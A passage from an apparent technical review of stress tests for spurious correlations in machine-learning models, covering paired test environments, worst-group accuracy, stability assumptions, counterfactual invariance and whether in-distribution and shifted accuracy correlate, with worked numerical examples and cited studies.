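*When the Preconditioning Exponent Turns Negative* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports a fully synthetic experiment. Each example has 60 core features that are usually zero, 60 spurious features built the same way, four weaker features that also help predict the label, and 3,000 noise features. The correlation between the spurious features and the label is +0.9, +0.5, 0 or −0.5, depending on the environment.

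All four environments use the same random numbers, so their labels, core features, noise, and the positions and sizes of their non-zero spurious features are identical. Only the signs of the spurious features differ.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise because a batch of unusually hard examples lowers every score together, and so mostly cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from another. In general,

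variance of the difference = variance of score 1 + variance of score 2 − 2 × covariance

With separate test sets, the covariance is zero. Suppose a model gets 80% right in one environment and 78% in another, with 1,000 examples in each. If the examples are unrelated, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 1.8 points and could easily be due to chance. If they are instead paired, and changing the environment turns 3% of the answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, the difference is still 2 points but its standard error is 0.6 points. Separate test sets would need more than eight times as many examples to be as precise.

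Zhang and Liu trained a linear classifier in each environment, chose its settings on held-back data from the same environment, and tested it in all four. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Correlation in training | Test at +0.9 | Test at +0.5 | Test at 0 | Test at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | 99.6 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 79.1 |
| +0.5 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 95.6 | 90.9 |
| 0 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
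| −0.5 | 85.0 | 91.3 | 96.2 | 98.6 |

The model trained at +0.9 loses 1.6 points between the first two tests, then 6.0, then 12.9. The losses grow, probably because the model combines many spurious features, as in the earlier example with two cues.

Avoiding leakage lowered the worst test scores in this experiment. If Zhang and Liu had chosen the settings by the worst of the four test scores, that score would have risen from 79.1% to 80.6% for the model trained at a correlation of +0.9, and from 85.0% to 88.9% for the one trained at −0.5. The correlation in the training data mattered far more, since the model trained at 0 never scored below 97.7%.

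Pairing environments does not account for differences between training runs, so testers still have to repeat the training. Zhang and Liu used only one seed, and they say that their smaller differences should not be read as precise estimates.

### Four scores that disagree

Researchers usually summarise a stress test with average accuracy, worst-group accuracy, the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy, or the full line of accuracy against agreement rate. These can favour different models. Imagine two detectors of collapsed lungs, tested on data where both diagnoses are equally common:

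| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse with a tube (aligned) | 96% | 70% |
| Collapse without a tube (conflicting) | 72% | 68% |
| No collapse, no tube (aligned) | 96% | 90% |
| No collapse, but a tube (conflicting) | 72% | 88% |
| **Average accuracy at 90% agreement** | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | 72% | 68% |
| **Gap, aligned minus conflicting** | 24 points | 2 points |
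| **Average accuracy at 10% agreement** | 74.4% | 78.2% |

Average accuracy on ordinary data favours X, and so does worst-group accuracy. The gap and the reversed test favour Y.

Worst-group accuracy is the most misleading score here for a tester who wants to know how a model uses tubes. Model Y scores poorly on it because it misses many collapsed lungs, but it misses them almost equally often with and without a tube. Lowering the threshold for reporting a collapse might prevent many of these misses without changing how Y uses tubes. It would also cause more false alarms, which worst-group accuracy may not reveal. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that improving worst-group accuracy can worsen other measures, including *precision*, the share of a model's positive calls that are correct.

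The gap shows that X relies on tubes more than Y does, but X can still be the more accurate detector. If p is the rate at which tubes match the diagnosis, from 0 to 1, the accuracy of X is 72 + 24p and that of Y is 78 + 2p, so the lines cross at a rate of 27%. A hospital that expects a higher rate would make fewer mistakes with X. The line is therefore the most useful of the four for choosing a model, provided that the accuracy within each group stays the same in the new hospital.

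Worst-group accuracy is also biased downwards when groups are small, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups, and each group has 100 test examples. Each group's score then has a standard error of 4 points, and the lowest of the four averages about 76%, so a model that is equally accurate on every group can appear to have a weak one. Larger groups reduce this bias, as does averaging each group's accuracy over several runs before taking the lowest.

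### What a report of the test should state

A reader can judge a stress test, and repeat it, if the report gives:

- the cue, how the tester added or varied it, and the agreement rate in every training, validation and test environment;
- the data used to choose the settings, how many combinations the developers tried, and whether anyone saw results from the shifted environment while designing the method or choosing its settings;
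- the results of ordinary training with the same network, the same amount of tuning and the same access to shifted data;
- the number of training runs, what differed between them, and the score of every run or at least the standard deviation;
- whether the environments share the same examples, and whether the confidence intervals cover variation between examples, training runs or environments;
- accuracy for every combination of label and cue, with the number of examples in each, so that readers can calculate the other scores themselves;
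- in-distribution and shifted scores from the same trained model, without retraining in between;
- exactly which trained model the results describe, since D'Amour and colleagues warn that a result for one trained copy of a network may not hold for another copy with the same design.

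## What must stay stable between the test and deployment

Developers run stress tests to learn how a model will do on data that nobody has collected yet, but no test can show this on its own. Suppose a model gets 90% of a test set right, and the deployment environment has the same inputs but with every yes-or-no label reversed. The model's accuracy there would be 10%. More test data wouldn't rule this environment out, and neither would unlabelled data from deployment, since the inputs are identical. We dismiss it only because of what we believe about how the labels arise. Yu and colleagues therefore call distribution shift an ill-posed problem unless the tester makes assumptions.

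The assumptions that help are *stability assumptions*, which state that one part of the process behind the data stays the same while another part changes. With one core feature and one cue, three factors describe the process:

P(core, label, cue) = P(core) × P(label | core) × P(cue | core, label)

A tester who lowers the agreement rate replaces the last factor and keeps the other two. In deployment, any of the three may change, and so may features the formula leaves out.

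### The label keeps its relation to the core features

P_test(label | core) = P_deploy(label | core)

On Colored MNIST, a model that uses only shape scores 75% however often colour agrees with the label, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. If 35% of the labels are wrong in deployment, the same model scores 65%. Its constant accuracy in the stress test doesn't predict this drop, because colour doesn't cause it.

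The formula also fails when the label causes the core feature and the label becomes rarer. Suppose the edge of the lung is visible in 90% of patients with a collapsed lung, and 10% of other patients have something that looks like it. If half of all patients have a collapsed lung, a patient who appears to have a visible edge has a 90% chance of a collapse, but if only 5% do, the chance is 32%. P(core | label) is the stable quantity here, so the tester should assume that it stays the same instead, and check separately how common the disease will be.

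Labelled data from several environments can refute this assumption if the tester can measure the core features, which is rarely possible for images. The data can't confirm the assumption for a new environment, because the check covers only the environments the tester has observed (Bühlmann, 2018, *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*).

### Nothing moves except the named mechanism

If the tester shifts P(cue | label), the assumption is

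P_test(everything else | cue, label) = P_deploy(everything else | cue, label)

If the mix of examples within the aligned and conflicting groups stays the same, a model's accuracy on each group stays fixed as the agreement rate changes. The uneven mix of easy and hard digits violated this condition and made a rule based purely on shape look sensitive to colour.

A tester can also break this stability by naming the wrong mechanism. Thams and colleagues describe a tester who changes how often doctors order blood tests for sick and healthy patients but forgets that testing also depends on age. Suppose half of the healthy patients are old, and doctors test 40% of the old ones and 10% of the young ones, or 25% overall. Old patients then make up 80% of those tested and 40% of the rest. If the tester raises the overall rate to 50% but keeps these two shares, 60% of the simulated healthy patients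 are old, even though testing doesn't change anyone's age. For a model that is right on 90% of the young patients and 70% of the old ones, whether or not they are tested, accuracy appears to fall from 80% to 78% because of the testing policy. If the tester had instead doubled the rate within each age group, the model's accuracy would have stayed at 80%.

This mistake is easy to catch before deployment. The tester lists the variables that the cue can't influence, such as age, and checks that their distribution is the same in the simulated data as in the original. But only data from the real hospital can show whether testing is the only thing that will change there.

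### Changing the cue leaves the correct label alone

correct label if cue = a is the same as correct label if cue = b

A suffix on "the" meets this condition. Negation in language inference doesn't, although researchers often list it as a spurious cue because "not" goes with the label "contradiction" in the training data. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives a pair of examples. If the premise is "I love dogs", then "I don't love dogs" contradicts it, while "I don't love cats" neither follows from it nor contradicts it. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "don't" gets the second example wrong, but a model that ignores "don't" can get the first right only by luck.

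*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes spurious features by two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label in an example that has both the feature and the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with neither would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a good model should use it together with the rest of the sentence.

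If a tester deletes "not" from a set of examples and counts every changed answer as a failure, the test penalises models for understanding the text. If the deletion changes the correct label in 60% of the examples, a model that always answers correctly would fail on 60% of them.

The alternative is to keep the cue and change the words around it, but this introduces new difficulties. Joshi, Pan and He studied another such cue, word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which in the training data suggests that the premise makes the hypothesis true. They tested models trained on MNLI, a large inference dataset, on high-overlap examples where the hypothesis did not follow. RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, got 93.6% right on examples from MNLI itself and 56.2% on examples from HANS, a purpose-built challenge set. The smaller BERT-base got 82.5% and 12.9%. HANS contains constructions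 that are rare in MNLI, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so the low HANS scores reflect both reliance on overlap and unfamiliar grammar.

Unequal accuracy on examples with and without a cue is weak evidence of a shortcut when the cue is part of the meaning. Joshi, Pan and He trained RoBERTa-large only on examples with high word overlap, balanced so that overlap no longer predicted the label, and the model still did badly on low-overlap examples. When they repeated the experiment using two exclamation marks after the hypothesis as the cue, accuracy differed little between examples with and without the marks.

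Data can check this assumption, but only with human help. Somebody has to read the altered examples and label them again.

### No hidden common cause shifts as well

Yu and colleagues have a short argument for why this matters. Let x be the input, y the label and u a hidden variable that affects both. In any environment,

p(y | x; environment) = sum over u of p(y | u, x) × p(u | x; environment)

Even if the label y depends on the input x and the hidden variable u in the same way everywhere, so that p(y | u, x) never changes, p(y | x) still changes if p(u | x) does. And p(u | x) changes whenever the hidden variable starts to influence the input differently.

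For example, suppose half of all reviews come from Amazon and half from Yelp, and the model doesn't know which. Of the reviews containing the phrase "as described", 90% are positive on Amazon and 40% on Yelp. In training, the phrase appears in 40% of Amazon reviews and 10% of Yelp reviews, so 80% of the reviews that contain it come from Amazon, and 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40, or 80%, are positive. In deployment, the phrase appears in 10% of Amazon reviews and 40% of Yelp reviews, so only 20% of the reviews that contain it come from Amazon, and only 50% are positive. The model still gives these reviews an 80% chance of being positive, which is 30 points too high, even though the percentage that are positive hasn't changed on either site.

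Yu and colleagues propose replacing p(u | x) with p(u), which means predicting as if the input carried no information about the hidden variable u. In the example this gives 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40, or 65%. This prediction is 15 points off in both environments, instead of right in one and 30 points off in the other. But to calculate it, the tester must either know u or make further assumptions about how the input is composed.

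Testers can't check this assumption from training data alone either, because different hidden variables can produce the same observed data. If they suspect a particular common cause, such as the site or the hospital, they can record it and see whether it changes from place to place.

### Overlap holds where the tester reweights data

if P_deploy(label, cue, other variables) > 0, then P_test(label, cue, other variables) > 0

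If the test data cover only 90% of a new hospital's patients and a model is right on 80% of those, its accuracy across all the hospital's patients can be anywhere from 72% to 82%. Weighting the test data differently can't narrow that range.

This is the easiest assumption to check, because the tester can count the examples of each combination of variables. But a combination that never appears among 1,000 random examples could still make up about 0.3% of the environment. With continuous variables, or many variables at once, most exact combinations are missing, so the tester has to rely on similar ones.

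Thams and colleagues' method of shifting log-odds always satisfies the formula because it never creates a combination that previously had zero probability. This makes the calculation possible, but it also means the method can't represent a hospital where such a combination occurs.

### The tested range includes the deployment shift

P_deploy is one of the distributions in the tested set

If this holds, the loss in deployment can't exceed the worst loss in the set. When accuracy changes linearly with the agreement rate, testing at both ends of a range bounds the accuracy at every rate between them, but not at rates outside the range. The earlier shortcut model, which gets 95% of aligned and 45% of conflicting examples right, scores at least 70% at rates from 50% to 90%, but only 55% at a hospital where the rate is 20%.

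Records from past environments can help in choosing a sensible range of agreement rates to test, and wide variation among them is a reason to test a wider range. Nobody can verify in advance that the range will cover the rate in deployment. After deployment, a hospital can measure the agreement rate on a small labelled sample and check whether it is outside the tested range.

### The cues that matter are among those the tester varied

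P_test(other cues | label, core, tested cue) = P_deploy(other cues | label, core, tested cue)

The model's accuracy is also safe if it ignores the other cues, but the tester would have to know what they are to find out. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, built a set of digits in which both colour and rotation can shift. In training, colour predicts the label to different degrees in different environments, while rotation is unrelated to it. These are the accuracies on the shifted tests, in per cent:

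| Method | Only colour shifts | Only rotation shifts | Both shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 |
| IRM | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 |

A tester who varied only rotation would report 62% accuracy for ordinary training and miss the fall to 25% when both attributes shift. CACM, Kaur and colleagues' own method, uses labels for the attributes and knowledge of how each one relates to the class. Even with this information, its accuracy is 8 points lower when both attributes shift than when only rotation does.

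No dataset can prove that a list of cues is complete, and real language tasks reportedly tend to have many unknown cues. A new environment can reveal that something is missing from the list if the model loses more accuracy there than the change in the tested cues predicts.

### Counterfactual invariance

Contrastive tests change one detail of an input and don't involve an agreement rate. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows when passing such a test means a model will do well in a new environment.

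They write X(z) for the input that would have arisen if the cue Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

except in cases with zero probability. Suppose Z is the genre of a film and X is a review of it. X(z) is then what the same reviewer, with the same opinion, would have written about a film of another genre. Swapping one actor's name for another's tests only a small part of this, because genre also affects the plot, the jokes and the vocabulary.

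Nobody can observe the same real review under two values of Z, so Veitch and colleagues look for signs of invariance in ordinary data. An invariant model can use only the part of the input that Z doesn't influence. Whether its predictions should correlate with Z depends on the causal relationships between the variables.

When the label causes the input, as when a reviewer's rating determines the words of the review, an invariant model's predictions usually correlate with the cue. Suppose a model ignores the cue and is right on 80% of each class, and the cue matches the label in 90% of reviews. Among reviews with the positive cue, the model predicts "positive" for 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20, or 74%. Among the others, it does so for 26%. The 48-point difference arises only because both the predictions and the cue correlate with the label. Among positive reviews alone, the model predicts "positive"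 for 80%, whatever the cue. So the right condition is that predictions and cue are unrelated within each class.

When **the input causes the label**, the condition can be the opposite. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. Suppose the cue is whether the review is positive, and all book reviews are positive and all others negative. Half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are well written, and a review gets many votes if it is well written or about a book. A model that uses only writing quality predicts "helpful" equally often for positive and negative reviews, so its predictions are unrelated to the cue overall. But among reviews that got many votes, only half of the positive ones are well written, while all of the negative ones are, because a negative review gets many votes only if it is well written. Within that class,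 the predictions depend strongly on the cue even though the model ignores it.

| How the data arise | Condition an invariant model meets |
|---|---|
| Label causes input | Predictions unrelated to the cue within each class |
| Input causes label, hidden common cause but no selection | Predictions unrelated to the cue overall |
| Input causes label, selection but no hidden common cause | Predictions unrelated to the cue within each class |

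The last row also requires the link between cue and label to be *purely spurious*. This means that once you know the cue and the part of the input it doesn't influence, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label.

A tester who picks the wrong row can penalise a good model. Kaur and colleagues proved that no single condition of this kind is right for every source of correlation. They also found that testers can identify the source from data only in special cases, so someone who knows how the data were generated usually has to specify it.

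### Why the independence conditions are not enough

Meeting the right condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient, because a model can meet it and still depend completely on the cue. For example, a model might answer "positive" if a review has the suffix "xxxx" and an even number of words, or the suffix "yyyy" and an odd number. If even and odd word counts are equally common for every combination of suffix and label, the model's predictions are unrelated to the suffix, both overall and within each class, even though swapping the suffix changes every answer.

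*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves more generally that, for a model with two possible answers, no set of independence conditions limits how often changing the cue would change the answer. A tester who can alter the inputs should therefore do so rather than rely on statistics from unaltered data.

They also prove that, in almost all models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that the cue doesn't causally affect. If the cue affects every variable, only a constant function is invariant. Full invariance to something as pervasive as genre may therefore be impossible for any useful model, and testers have to settle for invariance to particular changes.

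### When passing carries over to a new environment

Veitch and colleagues' guarantee covers environments that share a causal graph and have the same proportion of each label. They may differ only in how common the values of a hidden common cause are, or in which examples get into the data. Within this family, the invariant model with the lowest loss in training is also the invariant model with the lowest loss in deployment, provided that one of three things is true:

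- The label causes the input.
- The input causes the label, the link to the cue is purely spurious, and it comes from selection alone.
- The input causes the label, the link is purely spurious, and it comes from a hidden common cause whose effect on the label adds to that of the core features instead of changing how they work.

When the label causes the input, or when the link comes from selection alone, the guarantee extends to an invariant model's loss. The loss stays the same in both environments because the part of the input that the model uses has the same joint distribution with the label in each. When the input causes the label and a hidden common cause creates the link, the guarantee applies only to comparisons among invariant models, and all of them could do worse than before.

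The restriction in the last case is necessary because a hidden cause that changes how the core features work can make them relate to the label differently in each environment. No training data would be enough to learn the relation in a new environment. The guarantee doesn't cover environments where the label becomes rarer or where the cue starts to influence the text in a new way.

### The experiments with Amazon reviews

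To see whether enforcing the conditions helps in practice, Veitch and colleagues added a penalty to the training of BERT. The penalty measures the distance between the distributions of predictions for the two values of the cue, either overall or within each class. They trained a separate model at each penalty strength.

In the first experiment, the cue was a suffix on common words such as "the" in clothing reviews, and the label was whether the review gave four or five stars. The suffix matched the label in 30% of the 13,315 training examples. The rating causes the text, so the within-class penalty is the appropriate one according to the theory. Swapping the suffix changed as few as 1.4% of the answers with this penalty, compared with 2.8% for the best model with the overall penalty. A strong overall penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but accuracy on ordinary data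 was then very low.

The next two tasks used the sentiment of real reviews as the cue. In one, the model predicted whether the product was clothing, which affects the text of the review. In the other, it predicted whether readers had found the review helpful, which depends on the text. To test for invariance, the team replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The penalty that matched the causal direction made the models less sensitive to these swaps in both tasks. On the clothing task, the overall penalty made them more sensitive.

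They then varied the agreement rate between sentiment and label in the test data. Models trained the ordinary way did much worse as the rate rose from the 30% seen in training, and on the helpfulness task they were below chance when the rate was 80%. Models trained with the matching penalty did better on the shifted tests but slightly worse on the original distribution.

The helpfulness result comes from a somewhat artificial setup. To control the agreement rate, the team used different vote thresholds for labeling positive and negative reviews "helpful", and changed these thresholds between environments. The rule that turns votes into labels therefore changed too, and a hidden common cause would not normally change that rule.

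Their last experiment used negation in MNLI. They treated the label as the cause because the hypothesis writers had been told which label to aim for. The within-class penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy with little loss of average accuracy, while the overall penalty brought no improvement. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave every example the same answer and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero. These gains are consistent with Joshi, Pan and He's objection. Relying less on "not" helps a model that relies on it too much, but a model fully invariant to negation would misread many sentences.

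### Invariant causal prediction and transportability

Counterfactual invariance concerns individual examples and needs only one training environment. *Invariant causal prediction*, which Bühlmann reviews, compares several environments and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them:

1. For every subset of the features, test whether the distribution of the label given those features differs between environments.
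2. Keep the subsets for which the test finds no difference.
3. Return only the features that appear in every remaining subset.

In the earlier example, a core feature causes the label and the label causes the cue. If the environments differ in the spread of the core feature and the strength of the cue, the empty subset fails because the spread of the label changes. Any subset containing the cue fails because the cue's strength changes. The core feature by itself is the only subset that passes, so the method returns it. But if the environments differ only in the strength of the cue, the label has the same distribution everywhere, so the empty subset also passes and the method returns nothing.

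This caution keeps the chance of returning a feature that is not a direct cause at or below a level the user sets, such as 5%, provided that no environment changes the label directly and no hidden variable affects both the features and the label. If some environments do change the label directly, every subset normally fails with enough data, and the method again returns nothing. Applied to 6,170 yeast genes, it reported only eight cause-and-effect pairs, and experiments that deleted single genes confirmed six as strong effects. The method needs named variables, so a tester can't apply it to raw pixels.

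*Transportability theory* is broader. It uses a causal graph, with a mark on every mechanism that may differ between two environments, to determine whether a quantity in the new environment can be calculated from data collected in the old one. The simplest case is a relation that stays the same, because the tester can copy it. Other quantities need some new data. In the review example, a developer who records the site can learn from the old data that a review containing "as described" has a 90% chance of being positive on Amazon and a 40% chance on Yelp. Unlabelled reviews from deployment then show that only 20% of those with the phrase come from Amazon. Without new labels, the formula from Yu and colleagues correctly gives a 50% chance that a deployment review with the phrase is positive.

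### The cost of guarding against every shift

The main objection to invariance is that it discards useful information. Veitch and colleagues show this with a feature that appears only when the label and the cue are both present. For example, the phrase "the scariest film in years" might appear in every positive review of a horror film and nowhere else. Changing the genre would remove the phrase, so an invariant model has to ignore it. If the model has no other information and half of the reviews are positive, its accuracy is 50%. A model that answers "positive" when it finds the phrase and "negative" otherwise scores 95% if genre matches the label 90% of the time, and 55% if it matches 10% of the time. This model does at least as well as the invariant one at every agreement rate.

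When the link is purely spurious, this can't happen. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant model then has the lowest possible worst-case loss, as long as every value of the cue that occurs with one label also occurs with another. But that result covers the worst case over shifts of any size, and real shifts may be small. Thams and colleagues object that a diagnostic model ignoring all laboratory tests is safe against any change in testing policy but needlessly inaccurate if the policy barely changes.

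In Koyama and Yamaguchi's equations, the rule that uses only the core feature has an average squared error of 1 at any cue strength e. If e stays between 1 and 2, the rule 0.5 × core feature + 0.5 × cue has an error of at most 0.5, the lowest maximum any linear rule can achieve over that range. If e falls to −2, its error is 6.5. Ignoring the cue therefore doubles the worst-case error when a developer can trust the range, but protects against much larger errors when e might fall outside it.

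Bühlmann describes a method, *anchor regression*, that lets the developer choose a point between these extremes. It splits a linear model's errors into a part that the environment predicts and a part that it doesn't, and minimises

average squared unpredicted part + γ × average squared predicted part

With γ at 1, this is ordinary least squares. The expression equals the highest average squared error over all shifts up to a size that γ sets, provided the shifts add a constant or random amount to the variables in directions already seen in training. A γ of 4 protects against shifts about twice as large as those in the training data. This protection doesn't cover a change in the strength of a cue, as in the example above.

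Results on real data give the objection some weight. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, report that ordinary training often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. They say this is because the available environments often aren't enough to identify the invariant features, and because those features may predict the label poorly in the one setting where the model will be used. In their example, a skin-cancer model that must work for people with different skin tones could use only the causes of cancer, to be safe. But if a symptom looks the same across skin tones, leaving it out makes the model worse for no benefit.

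Causal knowledge can still help when developers use it less strictly. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that builds new input features using an approximate causal graph as a guide, without ruling out everything else. Under controlled shifts, its performance fell by a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest methods based on correlation alone. It also kept 91% to 95% of its performance when the data moved between US states or from 2014 to 2018.

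A few labelled examples from the deployment environment can show which approach suits it, and Yu and colleagues say that causal assumptions can't replace such data when the stakes are high. Kostin and colleagues calculated how many examples a developer needs to choose between candidate linear models, some more cautious than others. With their method, the number is proportional to 1 divided by the difference in the candidates' average squared errors, and they prove that no method can do better in general. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples may require a number that grows with the square of that ratio. Leaving constants aside, if the difference is 0.01, their method needs about 100 examples and the second method may need 10,000. A small sample is most useful when the candidates differ widely, which tends to happen under large shifts and is also when the choice matters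 most.

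## Controlled shifts compared with natural ones

A model that ignores a cue loses accuracy when the cue still predicts the right answer, so developers need to know how often spurious cues do harm outside purpose-built tests. One well-known result suggests they seldom do. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models on ordinary held-out data and on shifted data, including variants of the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite photographs and pictures from wildlife cameras. Accuracy on the ordinary data strongly predicted accuracy on the shifted data.

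If this pattern, accuracy on the line, held for every shift, developers could make a model more robust only by raising its ordinary test score, and a stress test would add little. Wenzel and colleagues (2022), quoted in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023), found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness and advised practitioners to concentrate on in-distribution error.

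The line is straight only after a transformation. Researchers convert each accuracy to a *probit*, the point on the standard normal distribution that has that share of the distribution below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, state the pattern as

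|probit(in-distribution accuracy) − a × probit(shifted accuracy)| ≤ ε for every model

where a is a fixed number and ε is a small tolerance. If a is positive, the line slopes upwards.

Teney, Lin and colleagues summarise Mania and Sra's explanation, which attributes the linear trend between models' accuracies on two datasets to mild shifts. The trend appears when each example is about as likely to occur in both datasets, and when a better model rarely misses an example that a worse one gets right. A harmful shortcut breaks the second condition, because a model that doesn't rely on the shortcut is right on many examples where it suggests the wrong label, while models with higher in-distribution scores get them wrong.

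### Which test sets can reveal a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited popular benchmarks and found that most show accuracy on the line. They argue that this pattern comes from the choice of test data. They call a *split*, or choice of training and test environments, *well-specified* if the best model that uses every feature in the training data does worse on the shifted test data than the best model that uses only core features. In a *misspecified* split, a model that uses all the correlations in the training data still does well on the test data.

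In Colored MNIST's pooled training data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. Following colour beats following shape only when that rate is above 75%, so the best rule in training follows colour, and the split is well-specified if the test rate is below 75%. A test rate of 80% is also a shift from training, but the colour shortcut still beats shape there.

In a well-specified split, models' in-distribution and shifted-test performance cannot lie exactly on an upward-sloping line. The model that uses every feature does better than the core-only model in-distribution but worse on the shifted test, so a line through these two models slopes downward.

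Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), explains in words that the shift must reverse the spurious correlation or sufficiently reduce its signal-to-noise ratio.

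Koyama and Yamaguchi's equations show that the second route doesn't require the cue's correlation to reverse. The rule learned at a cue strength of 2 was 0.2 × core feature + 0.4 × cue. Suppose the tester keeps that strength and changes only the standard deviation of the cue's noise, σ, which was 1 in training. The rule's average squared error is then 0.04 + 0.16σ². This exceeds 1, the error of the rule that uses only the core feature, when σ is above about 2.4. The cue is still positively correlated with the target, but it is now too noisy for the weight it was given in training.

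A cue can also become harmful by growing stronger, which tests that only weaken or reverse the cue would miss. At the original noise level, the learned rule is worse than the core-only rule when the cue strength is above about 3.85, because it then predicts values that are far too large.

### Auditing the benchmarks

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of natural shifts such as changes of hospital or country. They list the few well-specified datasets they found and suggest looking for more in natural interventions, such as a pandemic. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they also found that spurious correlations are a concern in Civil Comments, a collection of 2 million comments from news sites, so the problem isn't confined to images.

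One dataset can contain both kinds of split. If researchers train on two of the three Colored MNIST environments and test on the third, the arithmetic gives these results:

| Agreement rates in training | Agreement rate in the test | Best rule for the pooled training data | Its test accuracy | Shape rule | Well-specified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 10% | Follow colour | 10% | 75% | Yes |
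| 90% and 10% | 80% | Follow shape | 75% | 75% | No |
| 80% and 10% | 90% | Follow shape | 75% | 75% | No |

In the last two splits, the environments' colour correlations nearly cancel, so colour is almost useless for prediction in the pooled data and ordinary training does not favour it. This agrees with Salaudeen and Koyejo's experiments, in which ordinary training failed only when the reversed environment was the test. Averaging the three scores mixes one real test of the shortcut with two that can't expose it. Stanford HAI reports a similar warning from the audit about averaging results across datasets.

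On natural data, though, the audit is weaker because its result depends on which models the auditors train. The definition of a well-specified split compares two ideal predictors, but nobody knows the core features of a tumour slide or a wildlife photograph, so the auditors instead check whether a collection of trained models falls on a line.

Suppose several models follow colour on a share q of the images and shape on the rest. Each also loses s points in every environment because it is generally less capable. On the well-specified split, their accuracies are

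in-distribution accuracy = 75 + 10q − s

reversed accuracy = 75 − 65q − s

Relying more on colour moves the two accuracies in opposite directions, while greater general ability raises both. If q varies across models with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of s, the correlation between the accuracies is −0.59 when s has a standard deviation of 1 point and +0.78 when s has a standard deviation of 10 points. The split is equally well-specified in both cases, so a strong upward trend across a sample of models does not prove that the benchmark lacks a harmful cue.

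### Negative relations on natural data

Teney, Lin and colleagues found this kind of sampling problem in earlier work on Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset in which models look for tumours in tissue slides and the test slides come from a different hospital. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They produced 24,000 more with a method that trains 24 copies of the last layer at once and penalises them for relying on the same features.

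Among models built from the same pretrained network, those with higher in-distribution accuracy often had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern was faint among models trained in the usual way, whose in-distribution scores covered a narrow range, and obvious among those that were deliberately varied. In some plots, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with in-distribution accuracy, then fell.

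The team then kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot. The points formed a vertical band, with similar in-distribution scores but very different scores under shift, as Wenzel and colleagues had seen on some datasets. The negative relation was no longer visible, although the plot showed a subset of the same models as before.

They found negative relations on four of five further datasets. In one, a small version of BERT had to sort abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subject categories, with training and test abstracts from different periods. Another was Waterbirds, where they compared in-distribution accuracy with worst-group accuracy. The cue in Waterbirds was inserted, so the result adds no evidence about natural shifts, but it confirms that the pattern appears where we know a shortcut exists.

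These results disprove the claim that negative relations never occur on natural data, but they don't show how common such relations are, which Teney, Lin and colleagues say is difficult to estimate. The clearest pattern on Camelyon17 also depended on models that a developer would be unlikely to train, because the method forces them to use features that ordinary training would ignore.

They suggest informally that the relation depends on the size of the shift: it is positive for mild shifts, breaks down for larger ones, turns negative when features that helped in training become misleading, and vanishes for extreme shifts because no model does well. Experiments by Gokhale and colleagues, which they reviewed, offer some support. The relation was negative on three language-inference benchmarks with severe shifts and positive on question-answering data with milder ones.

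Choosing models by their in-distribution score can hide a trade-off between in-distribution and shifted accuracy. Lynch and colleagues reported no correlation between the two on Spawrious, where every method scored 98% to 99% in-distribution. Teney, Lin and colleagues object that tuning every model for the highest in-distribution score made any other finding impossible. Their objection is fair for the correlation, but it doesn't undermine the large drops in accuracy on Spawrious, because each drop is the difference between the same model's scores on two test sets.

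### Groups hidden by the average

Even when the relation is positive for a whole test set, it can be negative for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues search for such parts with a method they call OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training data, and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which models classify each shifted example correctly.
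3. Choose the size of the subset, then search for the examples of that number that make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

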